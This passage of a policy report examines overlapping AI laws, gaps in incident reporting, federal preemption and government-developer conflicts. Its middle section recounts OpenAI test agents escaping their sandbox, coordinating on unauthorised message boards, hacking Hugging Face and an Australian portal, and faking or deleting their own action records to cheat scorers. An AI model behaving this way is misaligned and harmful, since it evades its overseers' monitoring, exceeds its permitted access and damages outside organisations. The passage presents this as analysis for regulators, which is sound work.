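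Some comparisons are still possible. Officials could check whether getting reports within 72 hours, as New York does, leads to useful action that would have been too late if they had waited for California's reports. Researchers could compare how well developers follow their frameworks before and after audits begin in 2028. If every developer reports to every state within 72 hours, officials can't compare the deadlines, but researchers can still study the audits.

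There is no reliable estimate of what the overlap costs. Omaar does not estimate the compliance tax, and CSIS gives no compliance costs. A useful estimate would have to separate the cost of obeying one law from the extra cost of each additional one. A company that already has a framework for California may need only small changes for New York, but the Illinois audit is new work. Its price will depend partly on how many qualified auditors there are. New York's and Illinois's fees will depend on how much their offices spend and how many developers share the cost.

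Compliance costs may be modest for the companies that bear most of them. If the extra laws cost a large developer $2 million a year, that would be at most 0.4% of its revenue, since the heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. The demand on experienced safety staff is probably a more serious problem, because a company cannot quickly hire more people with that experience.

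The benefits are just as uncertain. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's reports begin a year later, and Illinois's first is due by January 1, 2029. All three will contain anonymised totals, so anyone who adds them up could count the same accident three times. The state offices could prevent this by using the same reference number for each incident.

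## What falls between the layers: the OpenAI incidents of 2026

The states' annual totals will count only the incidents reported to their offices, and the legal definitions exclude many incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, but lawyers disagree about whether any AI law required OpenAI to report the break-in.

A gap is conduct or harm that no rule in force covers, although lawmakers meant the rules together to cover it. Lawmakers leave many things out on purpose, so an omission is a gap only if it defeats the purpose of the rules. California's legislature wrote in the findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, that incident reports let the government respond when frontier models develop abilities that may threaten the public. An AI system that hacks a company without anyone telling it to seems a clear example of such a model.

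### Five kinds of gap

| Kind of gap | Why the rules fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The event does not fit the law's wording | A law covers AI accidents that injure people, but an AI system empties a bank account |
| Timing | The law has not started, or officials cannot enforce it yet | An accident happens in December and the law starts in January |
| Stage | The duty begins only later, usually at release | A model does harm while its developer is still testing it |
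| Jurisdiction | The authority has no power over the developer, or the report goes to a different government | A developer in one country harms people in another |
| Capacity | A rule applies, but nobody has the staff, skill or information to use it | An office with two engineers receives 500 reports |

Capacity gaps stretch the definition of a gap, because a rule covers the conduct on paper, but the public is no better protected than if there were no rule. A timing gap closes by itself, but closing a definition gap requires amending the law, and closing a capacity gap requires money and people. One event can fall into several gaps at once, so closing only one of them may not change the outcome.

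### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had stopped the intrusion and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

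Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off some of the usual safeguards and confined the agents to a test environment without direct internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

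METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and METR concluded that their main goal was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the first signs appeared weeks earlier.

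| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused, without recognising the wider problem |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
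| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says that its own alert revealed the attack and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit in November, says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Even by OpenAI's account, the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

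OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests, where the models were most dangerous. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The first gap was therefore in the company's use of its own safeguards.

### The states' definition of a critical safety incident

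Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. This made little difference, because all three define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They tested the break-in against each of the four categories.

| Category | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injuries |
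| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe |
| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Uncertain |

An event must meet three elements to fall in the deception category. One is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about this in July, because the agents might just have tried every available way to solve the task, and public accounts did not show whether they had hidden anything. METR's August report strengthens the case for deception. Agents studied how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some successful faking,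 all of it small in scale. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not its safety monitoring.

The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably meets this requirement, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. On KQED's reading, a developer could keep quiet about almost any deception during a test, when developers are most likely to see it.

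The hardest element to prove is that the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena note that it caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of the mass casualties in the statute. But the statute's list of catastrophic dangers includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a state lawyer could quote OpenAI's own description of the incident as a "warning shot" about AI agents taking dangerous actions that no human directed.

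Requiring all three elements makes the duty easy to avoid. If a developer's lawyer thought each element had a 70% chance of applying, independently of the others, the lawyer would put the chance that all three applied at only about 34%. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer has to know whether an event showed increased risk before it must report, although officials need the report to find that out.

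The public would not have learned much from a report anyway. SB 53 requires little more than a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and such reports are exempt from California's public records law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, told KQED that it was still a strong law and one the governor would sign, though he did not consider the work finished.

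### The European definition and unreleased models

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system's failure must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The break-in does not clearly fit any of them. Exposure of personal data might breach fundamental rights, and the cost of rebuilding Hugging Face's systems might count as serious harm to property, but the act does not say how much harm is serious. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns high-risk AI systems, describes incident reporting as an early warning system.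 That aim is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires harm to have already happened.

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits better because it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research computers.

The larger obstacle is the stage at which the break-in happened. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the incident probably falls outside the act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Developers run their most demanding tests before release, so the exemption covers the period when they are most likely to discover something alarming.

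Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take the opposite view, that this incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. The answer could depend partly on whether a released model is involved. OpenAI had already begun releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If their involvement was enough to trigger the duty to report, OpenAI had that duty only because a released model happened to join an attack led by an unreleased one. A developer that tested an unreleased AGI without a released model alongside it might have no such duty.

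There was a timing gap in Europe too, because the Commission's enforcement powers began three weeks after the break-in.

### Disclosure, investigation and inquiries

Much of what the public knows comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI disclosed its role one day after discovering it. Bastians and Herbosch report that it also informed the EU's AI Office, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI went beyond what the law clearly required, but this is weak evidence that companies will disclose incidents voluntarily, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was looking for the culprit.

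KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain a model. Other developers may have had such failures without disclosing them. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack as an outside check, but OpenAI largely set the terms. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the range of dates they could study and could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own computers or the company's response. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It stated that it had noted in the report any important removals by OpenAI.

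METR also disclosed that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time. This affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Public authorities then asked for more information. A group of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In Europe, the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The questions to Anthropic came after one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these events at all. The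 companies' answers could give officials the facts they need to decide whether it does.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The complaint relies on two general laws, neither of which mentions AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that unreasonably interferes with public rights, such as polluting a river. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53.

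The California Attorney General's allegations, which no court has yet tested, go beyond the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

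According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state's press release gives the number as "at least 80". Mills's *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (2026) describes them all as undisclosed, which is probably an overstatement. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) counts 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October. If all 19 are among the 80, roughly 60 remain undisclosed. But the two counts may use different definitions, and the state alleges that OpenAI has refused to give details of every incident it knows about.

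California is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. The two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, and about $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the complaint attributes to the attacking agents. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

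The main advantage of general law as a last layer is that it can apply to an unreleased model and an unforeseen accident, because it does not depend on a compute threshold or a list of reportable incidents. California was able to sue without first proving that the agents had deceived anyone or increased catastrophic risk.

The suit also depends on other layers for its evidence. It came four months after the attack, when Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR had already published what they knew. Headwaters Wire reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the robust monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's voluntary promises therefore help the state argue that the company misled people. This argument would be harder to make against a developer that had made no promises, and a developer that disclosed nothing might never be sued.

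General law is also slow and unpredictable. Judges may decide that an attack on one company did not interfere with the rights of the public, or that OpenAI's statements were too general to mislead. A lawsuit over this attack comes too late to prevent it, though a court order could make later tests safer.

### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI confirmed the case on September 5, weeks after its leaders learned of it, and called it misalignment. The company later filed an incident report with the Commission, whose spokesman would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the act's requirement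 to report without undue delay.

Nobody has shown that the wiki takeover caused measurable harm, so it is hard to tell whether it meets the EU's definition, but OpenAI reported it anyway. The company filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. Euractiv adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. A company may therefore report one incident and not another without officials being able to say which decision was wrong.

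The wiki also revealed a gap in detection that no definition can fix. Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor any regulator's caught the agents before the researchers did, and OpenAI cannot report what it has not noticed.

The Australian case mainly involved a gap in jurisdiction. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

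Even a prompt report under SB 53 might not have reached Australia. It would have gone to California's emergency office, and the law does not list foreign governments among the bodies the state may forward it to. A European report would have gone to the AI Office. Neither system guaranteed that the information would reach Australian officials, who could have checked the portal and warned patients if necessary.

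### Regulatory arbitrage

Companies can also use gaps between jurisdictions deliberately, by arranging an activity so that weaker rules apply to it. This is called regulatory arbitrage. Suppose country A requires developers to report every escape from a test environment, and each report costs $1 million in staff time and delays. Country B requires nothing. A developer that expects 20 escapes a year would save $20 million a year by testing in B, so it has a financial reason to move its tests if the move costs less than that. Moving the tests would not make the people at risk any safer, because an agent that reaches the internet can attack the same computers from either country.

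SB 53 limits this kind of arbitrage because it defines a frontier developer by what the company trains, not by where it runs a test. The EU's rules allow more of it, because a developer can avoid them by keeping its strongest model off the European market.

A developer can also choose the stage at which rules apply without moving anything. Under SB 53, letting outsiders use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company could give many partners access for testing before it had to publish the report that accompanies a release. This exception is useful because it lets safety evaluators see a model early, but it becomes a loophole if ordinary use is labelled "evaluation".

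Nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI chose where or when to run its tests in order to avoid a law. But such arbitrage could hide incidents like these, since most of the known ones became public through the victim, outside researchers or the company itself.

### Repairs and their costs

Arnold and Llerena would make developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody was harmed. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal a failure of safety measures. What OpenAI's team saw in late May would probably have qualified. With a 15-day deadline counted from May 31, a report would have been due by June 15, nearly four weeks before the break-in.

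A state office might not have understood why a one-page notice mattered. The duty to file one could have helped more inside OpenAI, where the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant. A team with a legal deadline would have had to explain the message board to managers and lawyers in June.

Earlier triggers would produce many more reports. If ten developers each had 80 incidents a year and each incident took an official two days to study, the work would occupy seven or eight full-time staff. A government could afford that, but it might struggle to hire people with the right skills, and they could overlook a serious case among the 800. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest urgent reports only for the most severe incidents and periodic reports for many of the rest. Where a quick report would distract engineers from an emergency, the developer could send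 a brief notice first and the details later.

The harm to candour may be greater. The companies that look hardest for incidents will find the most, and a complaint against OpenAI now cites its admission of more than 80. Other developers could conclude that it is safer not to count theirs. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and setting minimum standards for risk assessments so that no company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. But an official who sees only an anonymous total cannot tell which company needs help. A law could instead stop courts from using a company's report as evidence, while leaving the company liable for the incident. Victims would then have to prove their case with other evidence.

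Küsters suggests that the Commission use the Code of Practice or guidance to clarify how developers should report incidents that occur while testing unreleased models, or create a separate channel for reporting them. This would be much faster than amending the AI Act but weaker, because guidance cannot create a duty that the act excludes, and a company can decline to sign the code. Officials would also hold secrets about models that competitors and foreign spies want to copy. Still, Arnold and Llerena expect the models that companies use internally to be the most capable ones, often with fewer safeguards, so a reporting system that starts at release will miss much of what governments most need to know.

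They also want reports to cover harder questions, such as how difficult the escape was, how the company detected it and whether any harm is continuing. Agencies would need the power to investigate and to revise the reporting rules as they learn. Developers would then be less certain about what the rules will require next year.

Sharing information is easier once a report exists. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so officials in Brussels could use a report they receive to warn Washington or Canberra. Arnold and Llerena criticise some American state laws for restricting what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models. But each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. A duty to warn the victim directly would have served Australia better than passing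 the warning from one government to another, although a warning that spread before anyone had repaired the flaw could help other attackers.

For the most serious cases, Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. According to The Decoder, METR likewise wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. The Hugging Face inquiry took three people six days, or up to 18 person-days on site, besides the analysis and writing done elsewhere. Repeating it for 80 incidents would take roughly 1,440 person-days on site at most and about $32 million worth of model use, so investigators would have to choose cases carefully.

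None of this helps when the developer doesn't notice an incident. SB 53 already lets members of the public, such as the researchers who found the German wiki, report critical safety incidents to the state. The state must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public. Requiring officials to screen those too would take little work per report, though they would probably have to read many complaints about ordinary chatbots to find an incident like the wiki.

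## When one authority blocks or overrides another

Authorities conflict when one forbids, undoes or punishes what another requires or permits, whereas a gap leaves conduct without a rule. For example, if European officials order a developer to hand over a model for testing and American export controls forbid the transfer, the developer must break one rule or leave one market.

Conflict between authorities is a worse problem than overlap. A developer that must report an accident to five offices can satisfy all five by doing more work, but no amount of work lets it obey two rules that contradict each other. Conflict can also remove protection that people relied on, while overlap leaves each layer's protection in place. Suppose a company's own rule prevents 20 units of harm a year, and a government punishes the company until it drops the rule. The public is then worse off unless the government's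 action prevents at least 20 units of harm a year in some other way.

### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. A federal statute can specify which state laws it displaces. Courts also set aside a state law if nobody can obey both it and a federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's purpose. Lawyers call this preemption.

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, while a federal ceiling stops them from going further. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within seven days:

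| Federal law | Deadline in California (state law: 15 days) | Deadline in New York (state law: 72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Seven days, as a floor | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Seven days, as a ceiling | 7 days | 7 days |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rule | No deadline | No deadline |

The floor makes California's rule stricter and leaves New York's unchanged. The ceiling also helps in California but gives New York's officials four days less warning. A moratorium removes state rules without replacing them.

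### From the moratorium to the bills of December 2026

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation through a provision in a large budget bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the provision for fear of breaking the Byrd rule, which keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of such bills. Under the new text, states would have had to comply with the moratorium to get money from a federal broadband programme. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort, also voted for removal after a compromise collapsed.

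President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025. An executive order cannot void a state law. According to CSIS, the order instead created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". A state law stays in force until a judge blocks it, and the order did not stop states from legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois followed in July. The order may have made legislators elsewhere more cautious, but that would be hard to detect.

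In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, it would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling.

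Lawyers disagreed about how many other state laws the draft would displace. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper expected laws on companion chatbots to survive because the draft exempted general laws and rules about what happens after release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, was less sure, because courts often judge a state law by what it does rather than how its drafters described it. The Supreme Court once set aside a Californian ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law protected from state rules. A state law on how chatbots interact with children might be set aside for the same reason if companies could obey it only by training their models differently. Bullock also thought the draft would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law, including its ban on developing AI systems intended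 to produce child sexual abuse material.

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules. ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still preempt state safeguards and gave whistleblowers nowhere to report violations. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

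The proposals before Congress in December 2026 take the opposite approach to state law. Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in force. In six months, Trahan moved from limiting how strict state laws could be to letting states go further, although the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. To become law, any of the three would need either the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

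### The case for one national rule, and for state rules

People in different states use the same AI models online, so California's legislature can affect the models that Texans use, although Texans have no vote in California. Supporters of a single rule add that fifty different laws would be expensive to follow. This objection is fairly weak against the three existing frontier laws, which are nearly alike and mostly burden large companies, but it would be much stronger if thirty states passed laws with different definitions.

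Bullock makes a better argument, which is that the federal government is more competent than the states to regulate AI. It has far more experience of writing technical rules, and it would probably have to handle any serious threat to national security. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to cause the least trouble. Under the June draft, a federal agency could have licensed auditors, revoked their licences and set minimum requirements for their work. California has a similar weakness, since it cannot realistically make xAI replace what Bullock calls a "barebones" safety framework with a detailed one.

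These are reasons to pass a federal law, but not to bar states from setting stricter rules. For example, a federal agency could license auditors while New York kept its 72-hour deadline. Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework anyone had introduced, but concludes that its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good.

Supporters of state rules say that states can try out rules for later use in federal law. The June draft copied parts of its transparency section almost word for word from California's SB 53, though that law had been in force for only five months. Supporters also argue that state rules protect people while Congress does nothing. State rules do provide some protection, but California's difficulty with xAI's framework shows that it is limited.

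The choice depends heavily on how fast states would strengthen their laws. Suppose state laws prevent 10 units of harm in the first year, 20 in the second, 30 in the third and so on, while a federal law would prevent 25 every year. Over three years, a federal ceiling would prevent 75 units and state laws alone would prevent 60, so the ceiling is worth accepting. If Congress renews the ceiling for another three years, the six-year totals are 150 and 210, and the states would have done better. Bullock mainly worries about this kind of outcome, in which Congress locks in a framework that is adequate for 2026 while the models keep improving.

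A floor would beat both in this example, with 80 units in the first three years, because the stricter rule applies each year. The reason to accept a ceiling is political. Obernolte had long wanted to preempt state AI laws, and Trahan accepted preemption to get the federal rules. Bullock would accept a one-for-one trade, in which a federal audit rule displaces only state audit rules for frontier models.

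### Anthropic's limits on military use

A government can also clash with a company over the company's rules. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military customers use its Claude models for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

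The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3.

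The Pentagon mainly argues that an elected government, not a supplier, decides how to fight a war. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Government lawyers also argued that officials could not trust a company that had criticised them in the press to keep its models reliable. In May, two of the three appeals judges seemed sympathetic to a related worry. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box", whose behaviour the military could not fully predict.

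Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was not a sufficient limit. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's point about elected government is a good reason for it to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to penalise Anthropic's dealings with other customers. In court, the Justice Department described a narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers said defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Even so, the Civil Rights Litigation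 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process, and that the designation violated the procurement statute it was based on. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its supplier. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access models already in military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage,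 because officials had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before calling it a risk, and had kept negotiating a contract afterwards.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers acts that "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority found no requirement of bad motive in these words and looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk if it is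 willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, a Chinese report on the appeals ruling, notes that the statute in the Californian case defines supply-chain risk more narrowly, covering only adversaries who might deliberately sabotage or infiltrate a system. The courts do disagree about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had violated it, while the appeals majority found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit.

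Both rulings stood in November. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude from its systems. Lin's order still blocked the broader measures when the appeals court ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

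### Whether a company rule can work against the state

Anthropic's limits were a weak safeguard even before the dispute. They existed only in a contract and depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, because the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. They also bound only Anthropic's customers. If another supplier sells a similar model without such limits, the Pentagon can use that model instead, and Anthropic's refusal protects the public only to the extent that the other model is worse or takes time to install.

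The threat of a penalty weakens such rules further. Suppose a company would give up $500 million to keep a limit that its staff and customers care about. It will keep the limit if it would lose only a $200 million contract. If the government can also put $2 billion of its other business at risk, and the company has an even chance of winning in court, the expected loss rises to $1.2 billion and the company gives in. Anthropic held out, but a smaller company might not survive until the court rules. Other suppliers that see this may never propose a limit.

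A company rule can still do some good when a government opposes it. This one delayed the Pentagon, brought the dispute before two courts, and showed the public that officials and a leading developer disagreed about what surveillance the law allowed. But a rule against using AI for mass surveillance would be much more secure in a statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

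AGI would make both sides' concerns more serious. If a company owned the only AGI and could deny a government access to it, the company's unelected managers would have extraordinary power over that government. A government with an AGI that obeyed every order might no longer need the soldiers and officials who can now refuse unlawful orders. Neither a company's terms of service nor a defence secretary's judgment seems a sufficient safeguard against these risks.

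State law could add another conflict. If a large developer had promised in its safety framework to keep a model away from weapons, giving in to the Pentagon could violate California's SB 53 unless the developer changed the framework and published its reasons.

### The June export order

On June 12, 2026, the Department of Commerce barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, and CSIS reports that the order also covered Mythos. As Bullock notes, the order effectively required Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone, presumably because a company with a public product cannot easily check every user's nationality. According to Conner's October article in Lawfare, both models were restored on July 1, nineteen days later.

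The order overrode choices that other governments had left open. On June 11, a bank in Frankfurt could lawfully use Fable 5 to look for flaws in its software. On June 12 it lost access to the model, although European law had not changed and European officials had no part in the decision. No European law had required Anthropic to offer the model, so the company could obey the order without breaking European law. The conflict instead affected users who had relied on being allowed to use the model.

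A vulnerability in the model prompted the order, and whether the order was justified depends on how serious that vulnerability was. People who know the details disagree. If it was serious, the order protected people in Frankfurt as well as Chicago, seven weeks before the European Commission had any power to order a withdrawal. Bullock objects mainly to the method. The government was apparently caught by surprise and used powers not designed for AI models, and the company had no chance to respond.

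Sudden withdrawals can also reduce safety. A hospital or bank that has lost access to a model without warning may prefer one that no government can switch off, such as a freely downloadable model run on its own computers. Nobody outside the organization would then monitor its use, and the developer could not recall it if someone found a dangerous flaw.

### American pressure on European rules

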